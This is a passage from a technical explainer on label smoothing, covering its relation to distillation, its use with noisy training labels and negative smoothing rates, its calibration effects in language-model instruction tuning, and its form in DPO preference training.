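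Differences between images also seem to matter when a network learns from an earlier copy of itself. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* found that the gains from repeating this process correlated with increasing diversity in the teacher's predictions.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) measured students' accuracy separately from their resemblance to the teacher. In tests that included ResNet-18 networks on Tiny ImageNet, networks trained with label smoothing or a uniform teacher were at least as accurate as students of real teachers, but only the latter came to resemble their teachers, particularly in their mistakes. The teacher's information may help more when data are scarce. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that replacing a teacher's soft outputs with hard labels reduced the gains from distillation, most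 of all on small fractions of the training set.

### Evidence from language models

Sultan tested the equivalence on four text classification tasks with BERT, a language model, and its smaller version DistilBERT. If distillation were a kind of smoothing, it should make students less confident. Label smoothing raised the average entropy of DistilBERT's predictions on all four tasks. With distillation, the students' confidence followed their teachers'. Entropy fell on all four tasks when BERT taught DistilBERT, for example from 0.112 to 0.055 nats on a paraphrase task, and usually rose a little when DistilBERT taught the larger BERT.

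The size of the contrast depends on the smoothing rate. On the paraphrase task, the smoothed network's entropy was 0.690 nats, almost the maximum of 0.693 for two classes. Sultan had tried rates up to 0.9 and evidently chose a very high one. Distillation was also more accurate than smoothing on three of the four tasks, by 0.8 to 1.7 points, though each setting was run only once.

*Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) extends the comparison to language-model pretraining. Distillation from a teacher of 3.8 billion parameters improved predictions most on hard tokens. The calculated benefit of label smoothing is instead largest on easy tokens, because it is proportional to ln K − H, where H is the entropy of the token's distribution. The paper concludes from these opposite patterns that distillation is not a similar kind of regularisation.

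Only the distillation half of that comparison is a measurement. The quantity ln K − H is the distance between a distribution and the uniform one, so it shows where a model has the most confidence to lose, but not whether losing it would improve predictions. Training the same model on smoothed labels would test this directly. The comparison also doesn't show whether a smoothed language model would make a good teacher. Müller and colleagues expected text to differ from images, because their translation model predicted only about 80 per cent of its training tokens correctly. Its outputs therefore contained errors that a student could copy, with or without smoothing. With about 30,000 tokens and only 512 features, the model also couldn't place every token's template at the same distance from all the others, so smoothing may erase less information in that model than it did on CIFAR-10.

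## Training on noisy labels

Many training labels come from hurried annotators or automatic collection, and some of them are wrong. Label smoothing often raises the accuracy of classifiers trained on such labels by several points. This is surprising, because smoothing has the same average effect on clean labels as random labelling errors, so it should make noisy labels noisier.

### Smoothing as label noise

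Let r(k) be the true probability of class k for some input. Symmetric label noise of rate ρ keeps each label with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise draws a class uniformly from all K. The probability that the noisy label is k is then

(1 − ρ) r(k) + ρ/K

As noted earlier, clean labels smoothed with ε = ρ have the same average target, and so the same average loss. If the labels already contain noise of rate ρ and one smooths them as well, the average target becomes

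(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) r(k) + [1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]/K

If a fraction ρ of the labels are replaced with classes drawn uniformly at random, smoothing by ε gives an average target with weight ε + ρ − ερ on the uniform distribution. With ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.1, smoothing raises this weight from 0.4 to 0.46, which moves the average target further from the true label.

The equivalence holds only on average over many draws of the labels. DisturbLabel comes close to that average over a training run because it redraws its random labels at every pass. In a real dataset, a mislabelled image keeps the same wrong label throughout training, and a large network can memorise it.

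Many papers count only the labels that change to a different class, so their noise rate is ρ(K − 1)/K. With ten classes, ρ = 0.4 means that 36 per cent of labels are wrong.

### Inverting the noise

To undo known symmetric noise, one chooses ε so that the total rate is zero. This requires (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) = 1, which gives

ε = −ρ/(1 − ρ)

For ρ = 0.4 and K = 10, the rate is −0.667. The target is 1.6 for the given label and about −0.067 for each other class. These targets are not probabilities, but their average over the label noise is the one-hot target for the true class. The given label is right with probability 0.64, so the average target for the true class is 0.64 × 1.6 − 0.36 × 0.067 = 1. A particular wrong class is the given label with probability 0.04, so its average target is 0.04 × 1.6 − 0.96 × 0.067 = 0.

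This method is called backward correction. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?* that it combines the one-hot label with the uniform distribution, as label smoothing does, but subtracts the uniform part instead of adding it.

With one label per image, backward correction lets a network that can memorise its labels lower the loss without limit, even on wrong labels. When the other nine logits are 0, the loss for a given label with logit z is ln(exp(z) + 9) − 1.6z, which keeps falling by about 0.6 for each unit that z rises. If the network saw many independent labels for each image, the loss on labels that disagreed with the given one would rise with z and prevent this.

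Forward correction avoids the problem by applying the noise to the prediction instead of removing it from the label. Its loss is −ln[(1 − ρ) p(y) + ρ/K], where y is the given label. In the same example, the loss lies between 0.45 and 3.22 nats, so no single wrong label can dominate training.

### Accuracy with artificial errors

Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the training labels in three image datasets with random ones and tested on clean labels. The table gives accuracy in per cent with ε = 0.1. The CIFAR figures are averages of five runs.

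| Data | Network | One-hot | Smoothed | Forward correction | Backward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 80.44 | 83.95 | 80.78 | 77.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.98 | 80.98 | 79.66 | 77.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32 | 57.06 | 60.70 | 61.29 | 53.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 54.93 | 59.04 | 60.00 | 52.25 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.86 | 71.12 | 73.04 | – |

Smoothing added 3 to 4 points on the CIFAR datasets, much more than it usually adds with clean labels. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections, which assumed a noise rate of 0.1 when the true rate was 0.2. All three methods improved on the CIFAR datasets when their rates were set well above the true noise rate, and forward correction then generally did best. The paper calls smoothing "competitive", which is generous for ImageNet, where the best smoothing rate gave 71.55 per cent and the best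 forward correction gave 73.35.

Smoothing still helped when the noise was stronger. On CIFAR-100, smoothing with ε = 0.6 raised accuracy from 50.67 to 56.49 per cent at 40 per cent noise, and from 37.58 to 44.38 per cent at 60 per cent noise.

The gain came largely from images with wrong labels. Among the mislabelled CIFAR-100 training images, a ResNet-32 trained on one-hot targets predicted the true class for 39.9 per cent and the wrong label for 17.9 per cent. With label smoothing at ε = 0.2, it predicted the true class for 53.0 per cent and the wrong label for 8.3 per cent. Accuracy on the correctly labelled images also rose slightly, from 86.8 to 88.3 per cent.

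Changes in calibration did not match changes in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.111 with one-hot targets, 0.108 at ε = 0.1 and 0.156 at ε = 0.2. Both corrections worsened calibration at these rates, with an ECE of up to 0.266 for backward correction.

### Why more smoothing can help

Symmetric noise doesn't change which class is most probable. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, a clear photograph of a cat gets the label "cat" with probability 0.64 and each other label with probability 0.04. A network that learned these frequencies exactly would be underconfident but would make the right decisions. The drop in accuracy must therefore come from an imperfect fit, mainly from memorised errors. A regulariser can reduce this drop even if it leaves the average target further from the true labels.

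Lukasik and colleagues attribute the benefit to the H(u, p) term that smoothing adds to the loss. This term doesn't involve the labels, so wrong labels can't corrupt it. They prove that in a linear classifier, zero weights minimise the term, so it shrinks the weights much as weight decay does.

One illustration uses two compact clouds of points, centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Relabelling 5 per cent of the negative points as positive moved the boundary fitted by logistic regression towards the negative cloud. Label smoothing and an ordinary penalty on the squared weights each moved it back.

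The same paper also includes a simpler calculation for a linear model trained with squared error on centred data, in which smoothing multiplies the best weights by 1 − ε. This shrinks every score in the same proportion, so no decision changes. Shrinkage can affect accuracy only if it is uneven, as it can be with cross-entropy. How far the result for linear models carries over to deep networks is an open question.

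### Distillation from noisy data

A teacher that has memorised fewer wrong labels should also pass on fewer errors. Lukasik and colleagues trained teachers on the noisy data with label smoothing at ε = 0.1 and distilled them into students of the same size at a temperature of 2. On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher raised the student's accuracy from 63.98 to 64.48 per cent for ResNet-32 and from 64.31 to 65.63 per cent for ResNet-56. Forward correction of the teacher gave higher accuracies, 66.65 and 66.35 per cent respectively.

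The reported gains on CIFAR-10 are much larger, at 6.5 and 9.1 points, but they are doubtful. The accuracies given for plain distillation, 80.44 and 77.98, are the same as those of the networks trained without a teacher, so the baseline is probably not a distilled network. The CIFAR-100 results still show that smoothing a teacher can help by about a point when its labels are noisy.

### Negative smoothing rates

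Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, reach a different recommendation. They suppose that some rate ε* works best on clean labels, and ask which rate gives the same average target on noisy ones. Setting the total rate equal to ε* gives

ε = (ε* − ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The best smoothing rate is positive when the noise rate ρ is below ε*, zero when they are equal, and negative when ρ is above ε*. If ε* = 0.1, the formula gives a best rate of about 0.05 for ρ = 0.05 and −0.5 for ρ = 0.4.

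The result assumes that label errors are symmetric and, given the true class, don't depend on the image. It also covers pairs of classes that people confuse, if each is mistaken for the other equally often. Because it compares losses averaged over the random labels, it doesn't account for memorisation of one fixed set of errors, which smoothing seems to reduce.

The formula did very well on AG News, a set of news articles in four classes. One-hot targets worked best on this dataset when the labels were clean. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

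| Wrong labels (%) | ε = 0.2 | One-hot | Rate from the formula | Accuracy at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.79 | 88.20 | 0 | 88.20 |
| 10 | 86.99 | 87.79 | −0.15 | 88.00 |
| 20 | 85.67 | 86.80 | −0.36 | 87.75 |
| 30 | 83.47 | 85.24 | −0.67 | 87.21 |
| 40 | 81.04 | 82.39 | −1.14 | 86.43 |

Here positive smoothing lowered accuracy at every noise level, while the predicted negative rate recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise. However, overestimating the noise also hurts accuracy, which fell to 76.70 per cent with a rate of −0.67 on clean labels.

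The formula failed on Splice, a small two-class dataset. The best rate on clean labels was 0.8, so the formula predicts 0.75 when 10 per cent of labels are wrong, but the best rates were −0.4 and −0.6. Accuracy on clean labels barely varied among the positive rates, so ε* was hard to determine.

Wei and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on images, using three positive and six negative smoothing rates. The table shows the best result for positive rates and the best for negative rates. "Next class" means that every wrong label was the class listed after the correct one.

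| Data | Errors | Wrong labels (%) | One-hot | Best positive rate | Best negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 20 | 85.08 | 88.88 | 88.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 40 | 80.42 | 82.11 | 84.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | Symmetric | 60 | 75.34 | 74.21 | 77.42 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 40 | 48.03 | 54.26 | 58.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | Symmetric | 60 | 38.11 | 41.57 | 46.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | Next class | 20 | 88.32 | 90.49 | 89.70 |
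| CIFAR-10 | Next class | 30 | 86.27 | 87.90 | 88.33 |

Negative smoothing rates did better as the noise grew. But positive smoothing still beat one-hot targets in six of the seven rows, so the paper's claim that the advantage of positive smoothing "vanishes" under heavy noise is too strong. The CIFAR-100 results agree with those of Lukasik and colleagues.

The theory predicts the sign of the best rate here better than its size. The best rate on clean CIFAR-10 labels was −0.4, from which the theory predicts about −0.8 when 20 per cent of labels are wrong, but accuracy with that many wrong labels was highest at −6. A rate of −6 multiplies the one-hot part of the target by seven, which makes the gradients larger. This may partly explain why it gave higher accuracy than negative rates closer to zero.

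Negative rates also needed a warm-up, so Wei and colleagues first trained with ordinary cross-entropy for 120 epochs, then switched to the negative rate with a very low learning rate. With 40 per cent of CIFAR-100 labels wrong, a rate of −0.4 reached 56.97 per cent accuracy with a warm-up and 40.30 per cent without one. A rate of −0.8 reached 57.45 per cent with a warm-up and 22.63 per cent without. Networks tend to learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later, so a negative rate applied late strengthens mostly correct predictions. Using a negative rate from the start exposes training to the unlimited loss described above.

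The warm-up probably explains much of the conflict between the two papers. Backward correction is the same as negative smoothing, and an assumed noise rate of 0.1 corresponds to ε = −0.11. Lukasik and colleagues found that this correction reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about 3 points, but they describe no warm-up.

Neither positive nor negative smoothing matches the best specialised methods under heavy noise. Wei and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with 60 per cent of the labels wrong. Early-learning regularisation, which discourages a network from abandoning what it learned before it began memorising wrong labels, reached 88.86 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.82 per cent for negative smoothing and 75.01 per cent for positive smoothing.

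### When the best class changes

Smoothing preserves the most probable class for any ε below 1, including negative values. So if labelling errors have made the wrong class the most probable, no such ε can make the right class the most probable again.

Label smoothing does not remove the bias that arises when annotators mislabel one class more often than another. Suppose they mislabel 10 per cent of cats as dogs but 40 per cent of dogs as cats, and a blurred photograph has a 55 per cent chance of showing a dog. Its label will be "dog" with probability 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.375, so a network that learns the label frequencies will answer "cat". Smoothing at ε = 0.1 raises 0.375 to 0.3875, which is still below one half. The network should answer "dog" whenever the label probability before smoothing exceeds 0.35, but calculating that threshold requires both error rates. Wei and colleagues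 show that, for two classes with unequal error rates, the loss retains a term that favours the class with fewer errors even at the best smoothing rate.

Uniform smoothing can also distort decisions when the labels are clean, if the network can't fit every region of the data equally well. Li and colleagues measure the distortion through the Bayes error rate, the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. If R(x) is this error at input x, smoothing raises it in the training targets by

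ε [(K − 1)/K − R(x)]

With two classes and ε = 0.2, the increase is 0.10 where the classes don't overlap and 0.01 where R(x) is 0.45. Uniform smoothing therefore changes the targets most where one class is clearly more likely, and these regions affect training more if they contain many examples. A real network's fit in one region affects its fit in others, so the uneven change can move its decision boundary.

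Their remedy groups similar training examples into clusters, estimates how much the classes overlap in each, and smooths more where the overlap is greater. On artificial data with two overlapping classes, the test error was 24.82 per cent without smoothing. Strong uniform smoothing (ε = 0.6) raised it to 25.67. With the same average amount of smoothing distributed by overlap, the error was between 24.55 and 24.97. When the clusters with the least overlap got the most smoothing instead, it was between 25.44 and 26.03. This control supports the theory, but the gains on photographs were small. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, the error fell from 37.77 to 37.24 per cent, a drop smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

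### Errors made by people

Human labeling errors depend on the image, and some wrong labels are more common than others. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three workers labeling each CIFAR-10 image. The workers often confused trucks with automobiles, and they gave about a fifth of the snakes and worms in CIFAR-100 each other's labels. Some labels counted as errors were reasonable, such as "man" for a picture of a man holding a flatfish.

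The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-34 networks, averaged over five runs. The "worst" labels use a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one. DivideMix is a specialised method that trains two networks and separates probably clean labels from probably wrong ones.

| Labels | Wrong (%) | One-hot | Positive smoothing | Negative smoothing | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 0 | 92.92 | 94.77 | 94.92 | 95.37 |
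| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9 | 87.77 | 91.57 | 91.97 | 95.01 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17 | 85.02 | 89.80 | 90.29 | 95.16 |
| CIFAR-10, worst | 40 | 77.69 | 82.76 | 82.99 | 92.56 |
| CIFAR-100, original | 0 | 76.70 | 76.25 | 77.06 | 76.94 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40 | 55.50 | 55.84 | 58.59 | 71.13 |

On the human CIFAR-10 labels, both kinds of smoothing added 4 to 5 points, and the differences between them are about the size of the standard deviations. Smoothing also added almost 2 points on the original labels, so part of the gain is unrelated to label errors. On the human CIFAR-100 labels, positive smoothing added only 0.3 points, compared with about 6 for random errors at the same rate. Negative smoothing added 3.1 points, much less than the 15.6 that DivideMix added.

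Human labelling errors are difficult partly because they depend on the image. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also generated artificial errors with the same rates of confusion between classes as the human ones, but assigned them at random within each class. One-hot training did 9.0 points better on these than on the worst human labels, and negative smoothing did 4.0 points better. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, and networks memorise such errors more easily.

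Results are more favourable on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs, an estimated 38 per cent of which have wrong labels. Wei and colleagues report 73.44 per cent accuracy with positive smoothing and 74.24 with negative smoothing, against 68.94 for ordinary cross-entropy. The cross-entropy figure comes from a public leaderboard, so differences in training may account for part of the gain.

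Newer papers still use label smoothing as a baseline for noisy labels. *PENEX* (2025) compared it with a new loss on CIFAR-10 with uniform, asymmetric and human labelling errors, and the new loss beat most of the baselines on most measures. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) found that memorisation remains a problem even for losses designed to resist noise, based on tests on CIFAR-100 with artificial and human errors. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) showed experimentally that when the same input appears with different labels, smoothing is not necessarily the best way to discard irrelevant information while keeping what predicts the label.

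The best amount of smoothing also depends on the task. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) trained language models to judge the difficulty of sentences from noisy labels, and tried smoothing rates from 0 to 0.2. A rate of 0.1 worked best, and 0.15 or more made predictions worse. By contrast, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-100 peaked at a rate of 0.6.

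## Fine-tuning large language models

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict tokens in a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples so that it answers questions and follows instructions. They can use label smoothing in either stage, or in a later one that trains the model on people's choices between pairs of answers.

### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

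Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, uses instructions paired with written responses. The model reads both, but the loss covers only the response. If the instruction takes up the first m tokens of a text with N tokens, the loss is

−Σ ln p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}), summed over t = m + 1, …, N

Each term is an ordinary next-token classification loss, so label smoothing applies as usual.

Huang and colleagues compared open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions. The tuned versions were visibly more overconfident, although their developers had used different tuning data.

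The paper explains this with an upper bound on the error a model can make on unfamiliar data. The bound grows when the model's features become more dependent on one another, and earlier studies found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. But a higher upper bound doesn't show that the error itself is larger, and the proof assumes that every pair of features follows a two-dimensional bell curve.

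Fine-tuning on one-hot targets can make a language model overconfident. Suppose the instruction is "Name a fruit" and the written response is "Apple". "Banana" would have been just as good, but the target gives it a probability of zero. If the dataset has only one response to each instruction, nothing in it corrects this, and the model can keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of the exact wording.

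### Calibration on MMLU

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, on three instruction datasets. The number before the "B" in each name is roughly how many billions of weights the model has. They chose the learning rate from four values and used dropout of 0.1 throughout. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on MMLU, with five worked examples in each prompt and ε = 0.1 for the smoothed models.

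| Tuning data | Model | Accuracy, one-hot (%) | Accuracy, smoothed (%) | ECE, one-hot | ECE, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | Mistral 7B | 57.9 | 59.0 | 0.134 | 0.094 |
| Alpaca | Llama 3 8B | 63.8 | 63.6 | 0.113 | 0.073 |
| Alpaca | Gemma 2 2B | 52.8 | 53.2 | 0.343 | 0.125 |
| Tulu 3 | Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 60.3 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Tulu 3 | Llama 3 8B | 65.1 | 64.6 | 0.050 | 0.012 |
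| Tulu 3 | Gemma 2 2B | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.341 | 0.020 |
| OpenHermes | Mistral 7B | 60.2 | 60.2 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| OpenHermes | Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 64.6 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| OpenHermes | Gemma 2 2B | 54.1 | 54.2 | 0.353 | 0.016 |

Smoothing reduced the ECE in every row and changed accuracy by at most about a point. It also reduced the ECE on two other multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy.

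For models tuned on Alpaca, the paper reports the same six HellaSwag figures (accuracy and two calibration errors, with and without smoothing) for Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B, probably because of a copying error. The root mean square calibration error it reports for Gemma 2 2B tuned on OpenHermes with one-hot targets is 0.180, about half the ECE. A root mean square can't be smaller than the average over the same bins with the same weights, so the two measures must group or weight the predictions differently.

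The table also has no column for one-hot models after temperature scaling. In image classification, those models had a lower ECE than smoothed ones in every comparison, so these results don't show that smoothing is the best way to calibrate a tuned language model.

### Results in other languages

The same fine-tuning can affect languages absent from the tuning data. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this on translated versions of MMLU in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*. GlobalMMLU covers 42 languages with four options per question, and MMLU-ProX covers 29 languages with up to ten. The table gives the ECE averaged over languages, again with ε = 0.1. "Base" is the model before instruction tuning.

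| Model | Tuning data | GlobalMMLU, base | One-hot | Smoothed | MMLU-ProX, base | One-hot | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | OpenHermes | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.171 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tulu 3 | 0.051 | 0.185 | 0.043 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | OpenHermes | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | Tulu 3 | 0.041 | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.150 | 0.129 | 0.107 |
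| Llama 3.1 8B | OpenHermes | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.153 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu 3 | 0.023 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.143 | 0.163 | 0.148 |

One-hot tuning worsened calibration in ten of the twelve comparisons. The two exceptions are Mistral 7B on MMLU-ProX, so the effect is less general than the paper suggests. Smoothing lowered the ECE in all twelve, but by as little as 0.006. In Yoruba, a language absent from the tuning data, one-hot tuning raised confidence without improving accuracy, and smoothing limited the rise.

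Accuracy changed by less than a point in ten of the comparisons. The largest change was for Llama 3.1 8B tuned on OpenHermes, whose accuracy on MMLU-ProX was 25.9 per cent with one-hot targets and 35.0 per cent with smoothing. Smoothing probably doesn't explain such a large gain, because the same two models differed by only 0.1 points on GlobalMMLU.

A low ECE is also easier to achieve when a model's accuracy is close to chance. Gemma 2 2B answered about 37 per cent of the GlobalMMLU questions correctly, against 25 per cent for guessing. After smoothed tuning on OpenHermes, the average entropy of its answers was 1.67 bits, out of a maximum of 2 for four options. Its confidence was well calibrated, but so close to uniform that it may be of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. Smoothing made that harder for image classifiers, and the ECE doesn't measure whether it does the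 same here.

### Why the answers become less confident

The smoothed targets alone don't explain these results. The multilingual tests normalise the model's scores over the answer options, but smoothing spreads probability over the whole vocabulary. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so at ε = 0.1 the loss is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other by ln(1 + 9 × 128,256), or 13.96. With this gap between the right answer and three wrong ones, the model's confidence among the four options would be 1/(1 + 3e^(−13.96)), or 0.999997. For a ten-class image classifier, the same ε limits confidence to 0.91.

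A model that fit the smoothed labels perfectly would still have the same relative preferences among the possible answers when it is uncertain. If the true probabilities of four options are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, smoothing multiplies each by 0.9 and adds less than a millionth, so after normalising over the four options, the model's confidence in the first is still 0.7.

The benefit must therefore come from how smoothing affects training. The penalty on the correct logit's lead over the mean may limit how much fine-tuning enlarges the logits in general, including those for exam questions outside the tuning data. Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing also keeps the features more diverse, but these experiments don't separate the two effects.

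### Do small models lack the capacity for overconfidence?

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models of three sizes on the same data and found that label smoothing clearly improved the calibration of the 8B model, but helped the 3B model much less and the 1B model even less. They attribute this to the final layer. A small model with a large vocabulary may be unable to concentrate its probability on one token, so it has little overconfidence for smoothing to remove.

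Their argument starts with a bound on the size of the logits. Let D be the hidden size, the number of activations that feed the final layer, and let a be the largest absolute value an activation can have. Let c be the largest factor by which the final layer's weights can stretch a vector. The length of the logit vector is then at most ca√D.

For a given length, the most concentrated prediction has one high logit and K − 1 equal lower ones. With s = ca, the gap between them is

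g = s √(DK/(K − 1)) ≈ s√D

Softmax turns this into a highest possible probability of 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)), and the lowest possible entropy is

ln(1 + (K − 1)e^(−g)) + (K − 1) g e^(−g) / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−g))

A larger vocabulary raises this minimum, and a larger hidden size lowers it. The hidden size has much more influence, because doubling the vocabulary increases the logit gap needed to keep the same top probability by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

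The paper gives no measured value of s. To see how the bound would work, suppose s = 0.25 for all three models:

| Llama 3 model | Hidden size | Largest gap | Highest possible probability | Lowest possible entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2,048 | 11.3 | 0.39 | 7.8 |
| 3B | 3,072 | 13.9 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| 8B | 4,096 | 16.0 | 0.99 | 0.2 |

With this s, the 1B model could never be confident, while the 8B model could. But at s = 0.5, even the 1B model could reach a probability of 0.99998, and the limit would hardly matter. Realistic values are probably much higher. If the final layer's weights were independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common choice at initialization, c would be about 8 for the 1B model. With activations of about 1, the largest gap would exceed 350. The inequality is correct, but it probably isn't what stops a small model from becoming overconfident.

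The main results also fit the theory badly. Gemma 2 2B has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a hidden size of only 2,304, yet it was by far the most overconfident model after one-hot tuning and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's softcapping, which limits each logit to a fixed range and, they say, lowers the minimum entropy. But softcapping makes large logits smaller, which should raise the minimum entropy.

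One comparison matches the prediction. The original Gemma 2B has the same hidden size as Llama 3.2 1B but twice the vocabulary, and smoothing changed its calibration less. But the two models differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data, so measuring s and the logit gaps directly would be a better test.

### Memory

Large vocabularies also increase the memory needed to compute the loss. A batch of 8,192 tokens with a vocabulary of 256,000 has 2.1 billion logits, which take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Standard code stores several arrays of this size while it computes the loss and gradients.

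At each position, the one-hot loss depends only on the correct token's logit and the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Memory-saving programs can therefore calculate the logits in small blocks, add their exponentials to a running total for the denominator, and discard each block. The smoothed loss also depends on the mean logit, which some of these programs don't compute.

Huang and colleagues wrote a GPU program that adds up the logits while each block of them is still in the chip's fast memory. Computing the gradient takes little extra work, because smoothing only changes the target that the program subtracts from each probability. They used Gemma 2 2B to compare the time and peak memory needed to compute the loss and its gradients.

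| Program | Memory, one-hot (MB) | Time (ms) | Memory, smoothed (MB) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch | 28,000 | 96.0 | 28,000 | 104.9 |
| Compiled PyTorch | 8,000 | 55.0 | 16,000 | 62.3 |
| Liger | 5,349 | 154.8 | 5,349 | 155.0 |
| Cut Cross-Entropy | 1,164 | 72.4 | not supported | – |
| New kernel | 1,164 | 72.9 | 1,164 | 72.9 |

The new kernel uses 7 per cent of the memory that compiled PyTorch uses with smoothing, and takes about 11 milliseconds longer. In a test on Llama 3.2 3B, its training curves were indistinguishable from those of the standard code.

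Most models also allow an algebraic shortcut. Each logit is the dot product of the features with a token's weight vector, so the mean logit is the dot product of the features with the average weight vector. A program can compute that average once per training step instead of summing the logits. The shortcut fails for Gemma 2, whose softcapping changes each logit after the dot product.

### A tenth of the probability on random tokens

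Multiple-choice tests compare a few given answers, so they don't measure how smoothing affects text that a model writes itself. With 128,256 tokens and ε = 0.1, the uniform distribution contributes only 0.1/128,256, or about 0.00000078, to each token's target probability, but these contributions add up to a tenth of the total.

As with sampled translations, a model that matched its smoothed targets exactly and was sampled at temperature 1 would draw about a tenth of its tokens from the uniform distribution. The chance of generating 100 tokens with no uniform draw would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 100,000. Nearly every paragraph would contain several random tokens, and each could worsen the model's predictions of later tokens.

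Common sampling settings reduce the problem to different degrees. At a position where only one token is correct, a temperature of 0.7 lowers the wrong tokens' combined probability from 0.1 to about 0.0003. If every position were like this, 97 per cent of 100-token texts would contain no random token. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their total probability reaches p. At p = 0.9 it would remove the uniform tail, but at p = 0.95 it would keep about half of it, and roughly one token in nineteen would still be random.

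A real model may stay well short of this derived limit, because fine-tuning is brief and starts from a model that may never have been trained on smoothed targets. A direct test would be to sample long responses from the tuned models at temperature 1 and count the tokens that make no sense in context.

The limit matters most for pretraining, which lasts long enough to shape the whole distribution. The evidence on current practice is thin. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes a different addition to the pretraining loss, called z-loss:

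10⁻⁴ × (ln Z)², where Z is the softmax denominator

Z-loss keeps the logits from growing too large but does not prevent confident predictions. If the correct logit is 0 and all the others are −30, the softmax normalizer Z is almost exactly 1 and the penalty is almost zero, even though the correct token has nearly all the probability. The description of z-loss doesn't mention label smoothing, but that is only weak evidence that the developers didn't use it. For instruction tuning, Huang and colleagues state that smoothing "has yet to be widely adopted".

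There are also good reasons to avoid label smoothing in pretraining. As in translation, fitting the smoothed targets perfectly would raise the cross-entropy on the actual text by up to 0.105 nats per token, and there is less overfitting to prevent when a model sees most of its text only once or a few times.

### Smoothing preference labels

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model on comparisons, in which a person or another model has chosen the better of two responses to a prompt. One approach first trains a reward model to predict these choices, then uses reinforcement learning, often an algorithm called PPO, to make the language model produce responses with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. It computes a margin from the probabilities of the chosen response y₊ and the rejected response y₋:

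margin = β ln[π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)] − β ln[π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)]

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is a copy frozen before this stage, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. The model's probability that the recorded choice is right is σ(margin), where σ is the logistic function, and the loss is −ln σ(margin). This is two-class classification, and one-hot training again pushes the margin towards infinity.

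Some recorded preferences are wrong. If a share f of them are reversed, one can give the recorded choice a target of 1 − f and the other response f:

loss = −(1 − f) ln σ(margin) − f ln σ(−margin)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, attribute this loss to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who named it conservative DPO. The loss is label smoothing with two classes. The usual formula assigns the wrong class a probability of ε/2, which equals the flip rate f, so a flip rate of 0.1 corresponds to ε = 0.2. The loss is then lowest at a margin of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

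Software for preference training usually takes the flip rate f as input, even when the setting is called "label smoothing". An older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes conservative DPO with a `label_smoothing` setting between 0 and 0.5. The August 2026 version of *DPO Trainer* uses the same setting for the flip rate in a different loss, robust DPO, and no longer lists the conservative loss.

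Robust DPO makes the opposite correction. Chowdhury and colleagues designed it so that its average over random flips equals the DPO loss on clean labels:

loss = [−(1 − f) ln σ(margin) + f ln σ(−margin)] / (1 − 2f)

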